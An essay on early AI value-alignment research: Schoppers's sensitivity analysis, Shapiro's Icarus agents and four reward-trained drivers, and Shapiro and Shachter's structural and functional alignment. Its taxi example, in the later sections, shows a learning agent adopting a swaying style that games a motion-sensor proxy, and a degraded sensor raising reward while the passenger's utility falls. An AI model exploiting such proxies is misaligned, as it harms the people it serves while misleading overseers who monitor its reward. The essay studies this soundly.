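A transition's importance therefore depends on how often the system has the chance to make it and how much better one destination is than the other. These two factors correspond closely to the likelihood and severity that Schoppers had wanted his space robot's planning program to consider, but now they combine into a single number in units the user chose.

### A robot in the way

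Suppose a robot is working near an airlock and the crew wants a clear route back inside. If the route is clear, the robot has probability p = 0.1 of blocking it in the next minute. If the route is blocked, the robot has probability r = 0.5 of moving out of the way in the next minute. The crew assigns a value of 1 to each minute the route is clear and 0 to each minute it is blocked.

With only two states, the share of clear minutes is r/(p + r), so

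J = 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.833

The route is clear five minutes in every six. The sensitivities are the derivatives of J:

∂J/∂p = −r/(p + r)² ≈ −1.39

∂J/∂r = p/(p + r)² ≈ +0.28

Cutting the chance of blocking the route by one percentage point raises the average by about 0.014. Raising the chance of moving away by one point adds only about 0.003, so preventing a blockage helps about five times as much, per point, as ending one sooner.

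The factor of five follows from the general formula. Starting with a clear route instead of a blocked one gives the crew a total of 1/(p + r) ≈ 1.67 extra clear minutes before the effect of the starting point fades, and this gain is the same for both changes. But the route is clear five times as often as it is blocked, so prevention has five times as many chances to help.

A designer still can't conclude that prevention is the better project, because the sensitivities don't account for how much work each change takes. If a month of engineering could either lower p by one point or raise r by ten points, improving recovery would be the better use of that time. Prevention also has no advantage when the changes are proportional. Halving p to 0.05 raises the average to 0.909, and so does doubling r to 1, because J depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities.

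After choosing a change, the designer adds it to the model and recalculates the gradient. With p down to 0.05, a point of prevention is worth ten times as much as a point of recovery, but only five points are left to remove, and the last ones may be the hardest. The designer repeats the cycle until no practical change raises the average enough to justify making it.

### When two states look the same

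So far the designer could change p and r separately. That requires the robot to behave differently when it is in the way, for instance by hurrying. But suppose its sensors can't detect the crew's route. Both states then give the same reading, so the policy has to treat them alike, and any adjustment affects both probabilities. If x is a setting such as the robot's speed, the chain rule of calculus gives

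dJ/dx = ∂J/∂p × dp/dx + ∂J/∂r × dr/dx

Slowing the robot down would make it drift into the crew's way less often, but it would also take longer to move out of the way once it was there. The table compares some possible changes.

| Change to the robot | p | r | Share of clear minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.833 |
| Move 10% more slowly everywhere | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.833 |
| Stay closer to the tool rack | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.849 |
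| Pause longer at each stop | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.816 |
| Add a route sensor and move at half speed only when the route is clear | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.909 |

Slowing down has no net effect here because it harms recovery exactly as much as it helps prevention. Longer pauses make the outcome worse, even though they also reduce the more sensitive probability. The main attraction of evaluating the controller from outside is that the designer could discover this without giving the robot a concept of "in the way".

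In a larger system, hundreds of states might produce the same reading. The sensitivity of a rule attached to that reading is the sum of its effects in those states, weighted by how often each state occurs. A rule can therefore have a positive total effect but do harm in some states, and no rule based on the same reading can remove the harm without giving up some of the benefit. Shapiro returned to this problem with Shachter, and they asked which sensed features could serve as proxies for what a user cares about.

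The last row of the table also shows how much the missing sensor is worth. If changing the robot's overall speed changes both probabilities in proportion, no setting improves on 0.833. With the sensor, the robot can go slowly when the route is clear and hurry when it isn't, which gives the crew about four and a half more clear minutes in every hour. A designer could compare that gain with the sensor's price and weight. Memory might give some of the same benefit more cheaply, if a record of the robot's recent movements shows that it is probably in the crew's way.

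### Where the assumptions matter

The calculation requires a model with correct probabilities. If the true value of p is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the route is clear only 71% of the time, and a point of prevention is worth two and a half times a point of recovery, not five times. In his 1994 paper on robot software, Schoppers had similarly cautioned that one way of dealing with unlikely transitions would work only if the model of the robot's surroundings was correct. Rare transitions are the hardest to measure. A robot would encounter an event with a 1 in 10,000 chance per minute only about once per week of operation, on average.

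Sensitivities can also help here by showing which uncertain probabilities affect the result most, and so where more data would be most useful. Badings (2025) similarly uses partial derivatives of Markov models to reduce the number of samples that learning methods need. Other researchers did without an explicit model by estimating such gradients from simulated runs. That still requires a simulator that behaves like the real environment and someone to score the simulated states in the user's terms.

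A second assumption is that the values v(i) stay the same. Being blocked for a minute may matter more to an astronaut who is running out of air than being blocked all afternoon did the day before. The designer can account for this by splitting every state in two, one with air to spare and one without, but each such distinction doubles the number of states. If the crew changes its mind, the designer can put the new values into the same equations, but the robot will follow the old rules until somebody replaces them. The method also needs a single set of values, so a mission planner who wants more tools delivered per hour and an astronaut who wants a clear route would have to agree on how to weigh the two before the designer could start.

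The long-run average creates a separate problem because it doesn't depend on how the bad minutes are distributed. A robot with p = 0.001 and r = 0.005 also leaves the route clear 83.3% of the time. But each time it blocks the route, it stays there for 200 minutes on average, compared with two minutes for the original robot. Both robots have the same score, although only the one that stays for 200 minutes is likely to trap an astronaut outside.

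Rare disasters can have almost no effect on the average. Suppose the robot damages an air hose once in every 100,000 minutes and the repair takes an hour. If the crew scores that hour at 0, like any other blocked hour, the accident lowers the average by only about 0.0005. A redesign that made such accidents ten times as frequent would still look like an improvement if it kept the route clear for an extra 1% of the time. The user can correct this by giving the accident a far lower value. At −1,000 a minute, it lowers the average by about 0.6 and outweighs everything else. But then the whole design depends on a tiny probability that nobody can measure well and on a value the user may find hard to choose.

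The method handles permanent disasters even worse. If the system can never leave some state and has at least a small chance of reaching it from everywhere else, it will eventually end up there. The long-run average then equals the value of that state, whether the chance of disaster is 1 in 100 per minute or 1 in a million. All the other sensitivities are zero, so the designer can't use the gradient to identify the safer robot. A designer who worries about fatal accidents needs another objective, such as the expected time before the first one, or a discounted sum in which earlier minutes count for more.

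Finally, improving a controller by small steps can miss changes that work only in combination. Suppose that traveling around the far side of the station lowers the robot's average by 0.02 if it has no good rule for coming back, but raises it by 0.08 if it has one. Before either change, the sensitivity for trying the far side is negative, and the sensitivity for the rule about coming back is zero because the robot never goes there. A designer who followed the gradient would therefore make neither change. But the designer can calculate the head starts h(i) even for states the system never visits, and could still learn from them that a better rule for the far side exists. Checking these numbers and sometimes trying large changes in the model can uncover improvements that the gradient misses.

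### Who holds the user's values

In Schoppers and Shapiro's method, the evaluation happens during the agent's design. The finished agent has only readings and rules. It has no model of the user and no record of the values v(i), and it doesn't calculate J. Two crews with different values could receive robots with identical sensors but different rules, and neither robot would contain a record of why their rules differed.

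This arrangement allows the controller to be small and fast, which matters when it must react on time. The designer can use information that the robot will never have, such as accident reports or interviews with the crew, and can spend weeks on a calculation that the robot would have to complete in a fraction of a second. The robot also doesn't maximise a reward of its own that could differ from the crew's utility. If its behaviour turns out badly for the crew, the fault lies in the designer's model, the values, the limits of the sensors or the search for improvements.

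The disadvantage is that the robot can't use the crew's objective to improve its behaviour after the designer has finished. If blocked routes turn out to be twice as common as the model predicted, the robot can't detect that it is doing badly. Shapiro's later Icarus programs could learn while they ran because each contained a reward function, but the program had to be able to calculate that reward from its own sensors.

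## Icarus: one driving skill, four reward functions

Shapiro developed Icarus, a language for programming agents that learn, in his 2001 Stanford thesis *Value-Driven Agents*. A programmer specifies what the agent may do in each situation, often leaving several options open, and the agent learns from its rewards which option to take. Shapiro published the main experiments with Ross Shachter and with Pat Langley, a machine-learning researcher. Langley, Thompson and colleagues had already given the name Icarus to an earlier design in *An Integrated Cognitive Architecture for Autonomous Agents*.

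### Objectives, requirements and means

An Icarus plan has up to three parts. The *objective* is what should be true, the *requirements* are the conditions for acting, and the *means* are alternative ways to bring the objective about. Icarus checks them in that order. If the objective already holds, Icarus takes no action. If it doesn't hold but the requirements do, Icarus picks one of the means, which is the only kind of choice the agent makes.

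Any of these parts can contain further plans, nested until the program reaches a sensor reading or a primitive action, which the agent can carry out directly. An Icarus program starts again from the top on every cycle of sensing, thinking and acting, as do Schoppers's universal plans, which Shapiro and Gervasio consider related to Icarus. Unlike a universal plan, which has one reaction to each situation, an Icarus plan can list several, and the agent learns which to choose.

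To make that choice, Icarus keeps a value estimate for each plan. This is the discounted sum of future rewards that the agent expects if it picks the plan now and follows its learned policy afterwards. The estimate is a linear function of the agent's current readings:

Q(plan) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ

The x's are readings such as the distance to the car ahead, and the agent learns the weights w.

Deciding which readings go into the sum is difficult in practice. The value of slowing down depends on the distance to the car ahead, but a programmer has no reason to mention other cars in a routine for slowing down, and good programming practice is to leave such details out. Icarus therefore passes readings down automatically. If a plan measures the distance to the car ahead, every plan nested inside it, at any depth, can use that distance in its value estimate.

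### One cycle on the freeway

The program for the simulated car has a top-level plan called Drive, which amounts to five items in a fixed order:

1. If a collision is imminent, brake hard.
2. If there is a slower car ahead in the same lane, react to it.
3. If the car is not at its target speed, speed up or slow down.
4. If a faster car is coming up from behind, react to it.
5. Otherwise, cruise at the current speed in the current lane.

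Items 2 and 4 each open a further plan with several options.

Suppose Icarus is driving in the middle lane at 62 miles per hour with a target speed of 66, and the car 132 feet ahead is doing 56. (These numbers are invented, like the value estimates below.) No collision is imminent, so Icarus skips item 1. Item 2 applies because the car ahead is slower. Its plan first calculates that the gap is closing at 6 miles per hour, or 8.8 feet per second, that impact is 15 seconds away, and that Icarus is 4 miles per hour below its target speed.

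The plan then offers four means: cruise, slow down, move left or move right. It doesn't offer speeding up. If the current estimates are −40 for cruising, −44 for slowing down, −31 for moving left and −35 for moving right, the car moves left.

On the next cycle, Icarus starts from item 1 again. If the left lane is clear, it reaches item 3 and speeds up to 64, then to 66 on the following cycle. If another car pulls in front meanwhile, Icarus stops accelerating and returns to item 2, or to item 1 if the gap is dangerously short. Icarus learned the four estimates from experience, but the programmer chose the order of the five items and left "speed up" off the list.

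### Updating a whole stack of plans

The learning algorithm is an extension of SARSA, a standard method of reinforcement learning whose name lists what it uses at each update: state, action, reward, state, action. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r, and then takes action a′ in the next state s′. SARSA changes its estimate for the first action as follows:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

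The sum r + γQ(s′, a′) is a new estimate of the first action's value, based on the reward the agent received and its current estimate of the value of the next state and action. The old estimate moves a fraction α of the way towards the new one.

An Icarus agent never simply takes an action. It speeds up as part of getting to its target speed, which is part of driving. Shapiro's algorithm is called SHARSHA, for state hierarchy, action, reward, state hierarchy, action, and it updates the estimate for every plan in this stack:

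Qᵢ ← Qᵢ + α[r + γQ′ − Qᵢ] for each plan i in the stack

Here Q′ is the estimate for the primitive action at the bottom of the next stack. SHARSHA uses this estimate because the bottom plan inherits readings from all the plans above it and so has the most complete information about the situation.

For example, say the stack is Drive, Get to target speed, Speed up, with estimates of −30, −28 and −25. The agent receives a reward of −4, and on the next cycle it brakes to avoid trouble, an action with an estimate of −20. With γ = 0.9, the new estimate is −4 + 0.9 × (−20) = −22. With α = 0.1, the three old estimates move a tenth of the way toward −22, to −29.2, −27.4 and −24.7. (Icarus stores weights, so in practice it adjusts those to bring the estimates closer to −22.) The agent needs estimates at all three levels because it may have to choose between whole subplans as well as single actions.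 A car deciding whether to overtake needs an estimate for overtaking as well as one for each move involved.

Shapiro proved in his thesis that SHARSHA converges under a common set of Markov assumptions. The simulated freeway probably doesn't satisfy them, because whether the car in front will soon slow down depends on traffic further ahead that the learning car can't sense. The proof still gives some reason to expect SHARSHA to work on the freeway, but the evidence that it does comes from running it there.

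### Four drivers from one program

In *Separating Skills from Preference*, Shapiro and Langley (2002) called their approach programming by reward. They wrote one driving program, trained copies of it under different reward functions, and looked at whether the copies became recognisably different drivers. Only one car in the simulator was learning, and all the others followed a fixed table of reactions. The learning car had the same readings and six actions as in the drive to the airport.

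Shapiro and Gervasio summarise the four reward functions, each a weighted sum of a few features, and the behaviour that came out:

| Driver | What the reward function favours | What the car learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Airport | Staying close to the target speed | Followed other cars closely |
| Safe | Long times to impact with cars ahead and behind | Kept the longest following distance and strayed furthest from its target speed |
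| Goldfish | No speeding up, slowing down or changing lanes | Kept the shortest following distance and cut off the fewest cars |
| Reckless | Short times to impact, but also staying close to the target speed | Sought out near misses |

The goldfish driver has an imaginary fishbowl as luggage, and anyone who dislikes the fish can think of a queasy passenger.

Some of this is predictable from the reward functions. A driver that loses reward whenever a collision gets closer will hang back, since the car in front might slow down. But the safe driver's reward function doesn't include the target speed, and its large departures from that speed are a by-product of avoiding other cars. Item 3 of the program brings every driver back to its target speed when the road ahead is clear, so the difference must have built up in traffic.

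The goldfish driver tailgates, though nobody designed it to. Shapiro and Gervasio attribute this to a cruise-control effect, in which a driver who is reluctant to change speed tends to creep up on the car in front. The goldfish driver's reward function penalizes changes of speed but not closeness to other cars.

A passenger with a real fishbowl would probably be unhappy with this. The closer the car follows, the less time it has before item 1 takes over and brakes hard, and one emergency stop would disturb the fish more than a dozen gentle changes of speed. The designer had used the number of manoeuvres as a proxy for how much the water moves. The flaw in this sensible-looking proxy became visible only when somebody measured what the trained car did. The designer could easily add a penalty for short following distances, but would then have to retrain the car and check for other unexpected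 behaviour.

The experiment is good evidence that reward can program behaviour. Four copies of the same code behaved in clearly different ways, and most of the differences make sense given their rewards. There were no passengers, so the experiment couldn't show whether the behaviour suited anyone. Shapiro and Langley made up the four characters and wrote a reward function for each. The car could also calculate every feature in those functions from its own readings and actions, so the experiment avoided the hard part of the problem, where a user cares about things the agent can't sense. Shapiro dealt with that separately in the thesis, which includes a proof about when an agent's reward agrees with its user's utility.

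Other researchers were already collecting rewards from real people. *Cobot* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2002) describes a learning agent in LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world whose many human users could reward or punish what the agent did. In five months, 254 people gave it 3,171 rewards and punishments, an average of about 12 each, and it learned nontrivial preferences for a number of them. Shapiro's experiments depended on a reward in every cycle, which a simulated car can get from a reward function in its code without anyone having to supply it.

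Who writes the reward function also matters. Nearly two decades later, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applied eight simple sanity checks to published reward functions for self-driving cars and found flaws in almost all of them. Specialists wrote those functions to describe good driving, so there is little reason to assume that a designer would do better by guessing a passenger's preferences.

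### Twenty-four choices against twenty thousand

A program that has to learn its user's preferences from scratch isn't much use if the learning takes years. Shapiro, Langley and Shachter (2001) studied this problem in *Using background knowledge to speed reinforcement learning in physical agents*. They treated an Icarus program as an approximately correct theory of how to behave, and ran two experiments to measure how much such a theory helps. One examined what happens when the program can make new distinctions between situations. The other, which had the more striking results, examined the effect of adding structure to the plan.

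The researchers compared two cars with the same reward function. One used the structured driving program, and the other used a "flat" plan, the usual starting point for reinforcement learning, in which every feasible action is available in every situation.

Flat plans grow quickly. Suppose the program records only whether each of the six surrounding cars is absent, slower or faster. That gives 3⁶ = 729 situations. With six actions in each, the program has 4,374 combinations of situation and action to evaluate, even without accounting for its own speed or any distances. Shapiro and his colleagues counted over 20,000 combinations in their flat plan and 24 in their structured plan.

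The structured car learned about two orders of magnitude faster and still had the higher reward after 250,000 steps. The researchers had expected it to learn faster, because it had less to learn, but to end up with a lower reward, because the programmer had ruled out some policies that might have been better.

To get a feeling for the speed, imagine that the car makes one decision per second. Then 250,000 steps are nearly three days of continuous driving, and a hundredth of that is about 42 minutes. A passenger might put up with 42 minutes of odd behaviour from a new car. (In practice the manufacturer would do most of the training in a simulator, but a car that has to adapt to its owner can't do all of it there.)

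Shapiro and colleagues report that background knowledge improved *asymptotic* performance, the level at which learning settles. Yet the flat plan allows any feasible action in any situation, so with unlimited experience it should in principle do at least as well as the structured one. Shapiro and Gervasio attribute the gap to the flat car's failure to find the better policy in any reasonable time. Simple arithmetic makes this plausible. A car that spread 250,000 steps evenly would try each of the flat plan's 20,000 combinations about 12 times, and each of the structured plan's 24 combinations more than 10,000 times. Twelve tries are very few when the outcome depends on what several hundred other cars happen to be doing. The flat car therefore probably scored lower because it had not been learning for long enough, and a much longer run might have reversed the result.

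The comparison also leaves out the work of writing the structured plan. Its author had to know that a driver stuck behind a slow car should consider four options and that speeding up isn't one of them. This is common knowledge about freeway driving, but in a domain where nobody knows the sensible options, it might be impossible to write a good structured plan, and a bad one would lock in its author's mistakes. Both experiments used the same simulated freeway, so they don't show how common such domains are.

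### Keeping what is allowed apart from what is preferred

Shapiro and Langley drew a general principle from this work, which they called the *separation hypothesis*. It holds that an effective way to build intelligent agents is to "encode legal alternatives separately from preferences over those alternatives". In Icarus, the plans contain the legal alternatives and the value estimates contain the preferences.

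Shapiro and Gervasio mention two precedents. Prodigy, a planning program, stored its knowledge of which actions are possible separately from its rules about which to prefer. Game-playing programs do something similar. A chess program has fixed rules for which moves are legal and a numerical function for judging positions, so its programmer can make it more aggressive by changing the function without affecting which moves are legal.

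The same division is attractive for an agent that serves many users, because the manufacturer can test the legal behaviour once and then let users' preferences vary freely within it. For example, the reckless driver's reward function favours short times to impact, so a car free to do anything might well ram the one in front. Drive prevents this because item 1 makes the car brake before the reward function has any influence. Shapiro and Gervasio conclude that designers can construct reward functions for Icarus agents "in an unconstrained way".

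That conclusion is too strong, because it depends on the skill's programmer having excluded everything that ought to be excluded. The results include a counterexample, the cut-off, in which a car changes lanes in front of a faster vehicle. The other drivers did this more than the goldfish driver, so the shared program permitted it. The emergency brake keeps the learning car from hitting the car ahead, but it doesn't protect the driver behind, who has to brake when the learning car pulls in front.

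Learning makes an omission of this kind worse. A gap in the rules about cut-offs might never matter much for the safe driver, which loses reward when a car behind gets close. But the reckless driver earns reward when that happens. As it tries the options the program allows and settles on those that bring other cars closest, it is likely to find any such gap. The legal limits therefore have to be most complete for users with the most dangerous preferences.

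A designer could leave cut-offs legal and penalize them in the reward function, but the penalty doesn't belong there if the function represents the wants of a user who doesn't care about other drivers. The interests of everyone else on the road then have to go into the legal part of the program.

Chess is a misleading comparison here because its rules already exist, and a programmer can check a program against them. Nobody has a complete list of what a car must never do, so the skill's author has to write one and may leave things out.

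The program's small size does help. A person can consider what might go wrong in each of 24 combinations of situation and action, which would be hopeless with 20,000. An Icarus plan also excludes by default anything its author didn't list. Weld and Etzioni's softbot could assemble any sequence of commands that didn't break a stated constraint, so if a constraint was forgotten, nothing prevented the harms it would have ruled out. The simulated car can't invent a new manoeuvre, but it can use a permitted one in circumstances that the author's conditions fail to distinguish, or string together several that are harmless individually. For example, changing lanes in front of a lorry may be fine once but not every ten seconds, and a program that checks legality afresh on each cycle, with no memory of recent lane changes, can't rule out the repetition.

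The boundary can also be wrong in the other direction, when the program settles a choice that should depend on the reward function. If the car ahead stops suddenly while a lorry is close behind, item 1 makes the car brake hard, even if swerving into an empty lane would be better. The safe driver's reward function counts the danger from behind, but the program doesn't use it at that point. Item 3 has a milder version of the same fault. The goldfish driver loses reward every time it changes speed, yet when the road ahead is clear the program makes it speed up or slow down until it reaches its target. A passenger with a fishbowl might prefer to stay at 62. Drive's programmer evidently thought that every driver wants to reach the target speed, and wrote that preference into the part of the program that was supposed to contain only what is legal.

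Shapiro and Gervasio planned to let a passenger correct the car while it drove, but only by choosing among legal actions, so these faults would have remained until a programmer rewrote the skill. *A Value-Driven Architecture for Intelligent Behavior* describes another version of Icarus, also illustrated with highway driving, in which the agent repairs the conditions of its own skills when they fail. Such an agent might learn that braking is the wrong response when a lorry is close behind. But if those conditions also keep the reckless driver from hitting the car in front, the designer can no longer treat them as fixed and has to check the repairs as well as the original program.

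## Shapiro and Shachter: when an agent's reward agrees with its user's utility

The goldfish driver tailgated because its reward function counted manoeuvres, but a passenger with a real fishbowl would want the water to stay still. Shapiro had tackled the general problem in his thesis. In *User-Agent Value Alignment*, Shapiro and Shachter (2002) returned to it and asked when a user can trust an agent that describes the world in different terms from the user's own.

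Shapiro and Shachter presented the paper at a spring symposium of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The ten papers listed in AAAI's *Safe Learning Agents* show little agreement about what would make a learning program safe. One took a method from control theory, another recommended logic-based agents, and another looked at safe learning in primates, while Shapiro and Shachter looked for safety in the agent's objective.

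Shapiro and Shachter started from the principal-agent problem, in which an employer and a salesman both know what a sale is but differ over how much effort it is worth. The main difficulty is different for a user and an artificial agent, who "lack a common problem frame", as they write in their abstract. A taxi passenger thinks about whether they will catch their flight or feel sick, while the program driving the taxi has only a clock, a map and some motion sensors. A bonus for a comfortable ride achieves nothing if the program can't tell whether the ride was comfortable, so the designer has to express the incentive in terms of the program's readings.

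According to the abstract, the paper identifies conditions necessary for trust between such different parties, proves that a designer can always create them, and ends with distinctions for ranking agents by the expected quality of their behaviour. The definitions below come from Shapiro and Gervasio's summary of the work a year later. That summary gives them in words, so the formulas here are reconstructed, and the taxi example is invented.

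### Structural and functional alignment

Let U be the user's utility, and let x stand for the features in the agent's reward function. Shapiro and Gervasio describe *structural alignment* as a conditional independence relation, which ensures that the agent can affect the user's utility only through features that also enter its reward. For every action a that can lead to x,

E[U | x, a] = E[U | x]

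In words, once the designer knows x, finding out which action produced it doesn't change the utility the user can expect. (Full independence is a slightly stronger condition, but the proof needs only the averages.)

*Functional alignment* means that the action with the highest expected reward for the agent is also the one the user prefers. Structural alignment depends on which features the reward function contains, while functional alignment also depends on the numbers attached to them.

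A designer who has structural alignment can get functional alignment by setting the reward for each x to the user's expected utility given x, so that R(x) = E[U | x]. The expected reward of any action is then

E[R | a] = Σₓ P(x | a) R(x)

= Σₓ P(x | a) E[U | x]

= Σₓ P(x | a) E[U | x, a]

= E[U | a]

The second line substitutes the designer's chosen reward. The third uses structural alignment, and the fourth averages over everything the action might lead to. Since expected reward equals expected utility for every action, the agent and user rank all actions in the same order, which is more than functional alignment requires. If the agent observes something before it chooses, the argument still works as long as that observation, too, reveals nothing more about U once x is known.

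The result means that the designer has to find out what each x is worth to the user, but doesn't need to know how likely each action is to produce it, because the agent can learn those probabilities from experience. For example, a designer can set the reward for a taxi without knowing which streets are fast, and the reward remains correct if the taxi moves to another city, as long as each x is worth the same there.

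An agent can also choose correctly by luck. If driving smoothly happened to be the best way to arrive on time, a taxi rewarded only for punctuality would give its passenger the best ride available, but it might stop doing so if the traffic changed. Shapiro and Shachter's claim that their conditions are necessary is reasonable if trusting an agent means relying on it before anyone knows what it will learn.

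The equation is also stricter than the everyday description of structural alignment. Suppose rough roads make passengers sick and also set off a sensor for hard manoeuvres, but the manoeuvres themselves do no harm. The taxi's driving then has no effect on nausea, so it can't affect the passenger through any feature missing from the reward. Yet passengers feel sick more often after rides that set off the sensor. If a designer puts this correlation into the reward, the taxi will drive slowly to avoid setting off the sensor, and its passengers will be late and just as sick. The equation rules this case out because the taxi's action still gives information about nausea once the sensor reading is known. A reading after gentle driving points to a rough road, whereas the same reading after wild driving may be due to the driving. Adding the state of the road to x would solve the problem.

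### A taxi that learns to sway

Suppose a passenger's utility is 100 for arriving on time, minus 60 for feeling sick. The taxi can drive fast, which gives a 0.9 chance of arriving on time and a 0.5 chance of nausea, or smoothly, which gives chances of 0.8 and 0.15. The passenger's expected utility is 90 − 30 = 60 for fast driving and 80 − 9 = 71 for smooth driving. If the taxi's only reward is 100 for arriving on time, its expected reward is 90 for driving fast and 80 for driving smoothly, so it drives fast, and the passenger's expected utility is 11 points lower than it would be with smooth driving.

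The designer uses a motion sensor to detect hard manoeuvres, because a nausea sensor would be hard to install. In test rides, passengers feel sick after 60% of rides with a hard manoeuvre and 10% of the others, whichever style the taxi used. The designer therefore deducts 60 × 0.6 = 36 points from the reward after a ride with a hard manoeuvre, and 60 × 0.1 = 6 points after any other ride.

Hard manoeuvres occur in 80% of fast rides and 10% of smooth ones. The expected deduction is 0.8 × 36 + 0.2 × 6 = 30 for driving fast and 0.1 × 36 + 0.9 × 6 = 9 for driving smoothly. The taxi's scores are now 60 for driving fast and 71 for driving smoothly, the same as the passenger's, so it drives smoothly.

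The motion sensor is a *surrogate feature*, something the agent can sense that stands in for something the user cares about but the agent can't sense. It is a rather poor guide to how any particular passenger feels, since four in ten feel fine after a hard manoeuvre. This doesn't affect the taxi's choice, because the sensor is wrong at the same rate under both driving styles. A surrogate can be wrong quite often without harm, provided that the agent's behaviour doesn't change how often it is wrong.

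Suppose the taxi learns a third style, in which it weaves gently between lanes. Weaving gets the passenger there on time in 95% of rides and causes a hard manoeuvre in only 10%, but it makes 70% of passengers sick.

| Style | On time | Hard manoeuvre | Nausea | Score with punctuality reward | Score with motion sensor | Passenger's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 90 | 60 | 60 |
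| Smooth | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 80 | 71 | 71 |
| Swaying | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 95 | 86 | 53 |

The taxi scores swaying at 86 and adopts it, which leaves the passenger worse off than fast driving would. Structural alignment has failed because knowing the driving style now helps a great deal in predicting sickness, even when the sensor reading is known. Among rides without a hard manoeuvre, about 71% make the passenger sick if the taxi swayed, compared with 10% if it drove fast or smoothly.

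Changing the weights on punctuality and hard manoeuvres can't fix this, because swaying sets off the sensor as often as smooth driving does and is more punctual. Smooth driving would rank first only if the weights penalized arriving on time. The designer needs another feature, such as a sensor for side-to-side motion. By contrast, a designer who has the right features but deducts too little for hard manoeuvres only has to change a number. If the only options are fast and smooth driving, any extra deduction above about 14 points makes the taxi drive smoothly, although the correct figure is 30.

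A designer also can't count on luck to avoid this failure. A driving style that harms the passenger without setting off the sensor scores higher than it should, so a learning agent that comes across several such styles will tend to settle on one of them. Test rides give little warning, because the sensor works perfectly for fast and smooth driving, the only styles anyone has tried. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) later modelled reward functions that cover only some of the things a person values.

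A program that offered only fast and smooth driving would rule out swaying. But most programs build a driving style out of smaller actions, and a taxi that is allowed to change lanes can sway by doing so repeatedly.

### Why suitable features always exist

Shapiro and Gervasio argue that a designer can always establish structural alignment, because x can be the full set of the agent's actions and observations. If x includes the action, the action can't add any information to x, so the equation holds. For the taxi, the designer would include the driving style in x and assign a reward of 60 to driving fast, 71 to driving smoothly and 53 to swaying.

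The construction is valid, but in such a small example it leaves the agent with almost nothing to do. The designer has already worked out the expected utility of each style, and the taxi only picks the style with the highest. The result guarantees that a suitable reward function exists for any user and any agent, even one with very bad sensors, but finding that function may be no easier than making the agent's decisions by hand.

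A real drive also consists of many actions, and the effect of each may depend on earlier ones. The tenth sharp bend in a row makes a passenger feel sicker than the first, even if the motion sensor gives the same reading for both. If x contains only the current action and reading, it violates structural alignment, because the expected utility also depends on what the taxi did before. The construction works over a whole drive only if the "full set" includes the history. Once everything the agent has sensed and done is known, its reasons for choosing those actions add no information about the passenger's condition.

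The simulated freeway car has six actions, so there are 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, possible action sequences over ten cycles, not counting differences in what the car observed. Nobody can assign a sensible utility to each of these histories. A good surrogate replaces most of the history with a small summary. If nausea depends only on the number of sharp bends in the last five minutes, a counter is enough, and the designer can ignore the order of the bends and everything else the taxi did.

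### The "be all you can be" guarantee

Shapiro and Gervasio conclude that an aligned agent will do everything it can to maximise human utility, and that the designer knows this before sending the agent out to learn. They call this the "be all you can be" guarantee and hope it will make people more willing to trust highly autonomous agents. The designer checks the agent's reward function instead of trying to predict and check everything a learning program might do.

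This is attractive because learning can produce habits that nobody planned, like the goldfish driver's tailgating. If the reward function is aligned, an unplanned habit that raises the agent's expected reward is good for the user on average, so the designer doesn't need to anticipate it.

But the guarantee is limited by what the agent can do. An aligned taxi that can only drive fast still gives its passenger a utility of only 60. If a human driver offers a ride worth 75, the passenger should turn down even the aligned taxi that drives smoothly. If the only alternative is a bus worth 50, the passenger should accept the misaligned, swaying taxi, whose ride is worth 53. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* analyzes this trade-off in general, concluding that misalignment limits when a principal should delegate even to an agent with superior abilities, but that an agent's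 greater reach can sometimes outweigh the misalignment.

The definitions also let a user rank agents, though the abstract of the 2002 paper doesn't list the distinctions Shapiro and Shachter used. When each reward function equals the same user's expected utility, the agents' expected rewards are in the same units, so the user can compare them directly. A taxi with an expected reward of 71 is better for the user than one with an expected reward of 60. Without alignment, the comparison doesn't show which agent is better for the user, since the punctuality-only taxi has an expected reward of 95 for the ride its passenger likes least.

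Improving an agent also has different effects depending on whether it is aligned. If the reward is still correct for what a new option does, giving an aligned agent that option can't lower the best expected utility available to it, because it can ignore the option. A new option can leave a misaligned agent's user worse off. Adding swaying to the taxi's options, for example, raised its expected reward by 15 points and lowered the passenger's utility by 18. Similarly, better learning algorithms bring an aligned agent closer to what its user wants but help a misaligned one find the ride with the undetected harm.

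### Learning that falls short

The guarantee concerns what the agent tries to maximise, and a learning agent may take a long time to learn to maximise it, or never do so. Even with a perfectly aligned reward function, the freeway car with the flat plan would have driven its passenger worse than the car with the structured plan. Icarus also uses linear value estimates, so if the true values are not linear, more experience may not correct the error.

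Users also lose utility while the agent is learning. A taxi that tries fast driving on 50 rides before concluding that smooth driving is better leaves its passengers 550 points worse off. That may be acceptable when the worst outcome is nausea, but it wouldn't be if one of the styles the taxi had to try caused crashes. The fixed part of the program has to prevent crashes, because a reward function can only discourage them after the agent has some reason to expect them.

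Alignment helps even before the agent has finished learning. Expected reward equals expected utility for every action, not just the best one, so any change in behaviour that raises the agent's average reward also raises the user's average utility. The designer can therefore monitor an aligned taxi's progress from its reward, without asking passengers about their rides.

### When the world changes after assessment

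Changes cause trouble when they alter what a reading means for the user. Roadworks that make fast driving less likely to get the user there on time do no damage, because the taxi can learn this from its own rides and the reward for arriving on time stays the same.

If the taxi's motion sensor wears out until it registers only 40% of the rides with a hard manoeuvre, the taxi records a hard manoeuvre in 32% of fast rides and 4% of smooth rides. It then scores fast driving at about 74 and smooth driving at about 73, so it goes back to driving fast. Its average reward rises from 71 to about 74, while the passenger's utility falls from 71 to 60. A designer who relied on the reward to monitor the taxi would conclude that it had improved.

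In 2004, AAAI held another symposium, on systems that must work with people over long periods. In the symposium's *Preface*, its chairs, James Gunderson and Cheryl Martin, write that designers should expect equipment to degrade, human preferences and needs to change, the surroundings to drift, and possibly even high-level goals to shift. Each of these changes can invalidate an assessment that was correct when the designer made it. The 2002 guarantee covers an agent after deployment only as long as the relation between x and the user's utility does not change.

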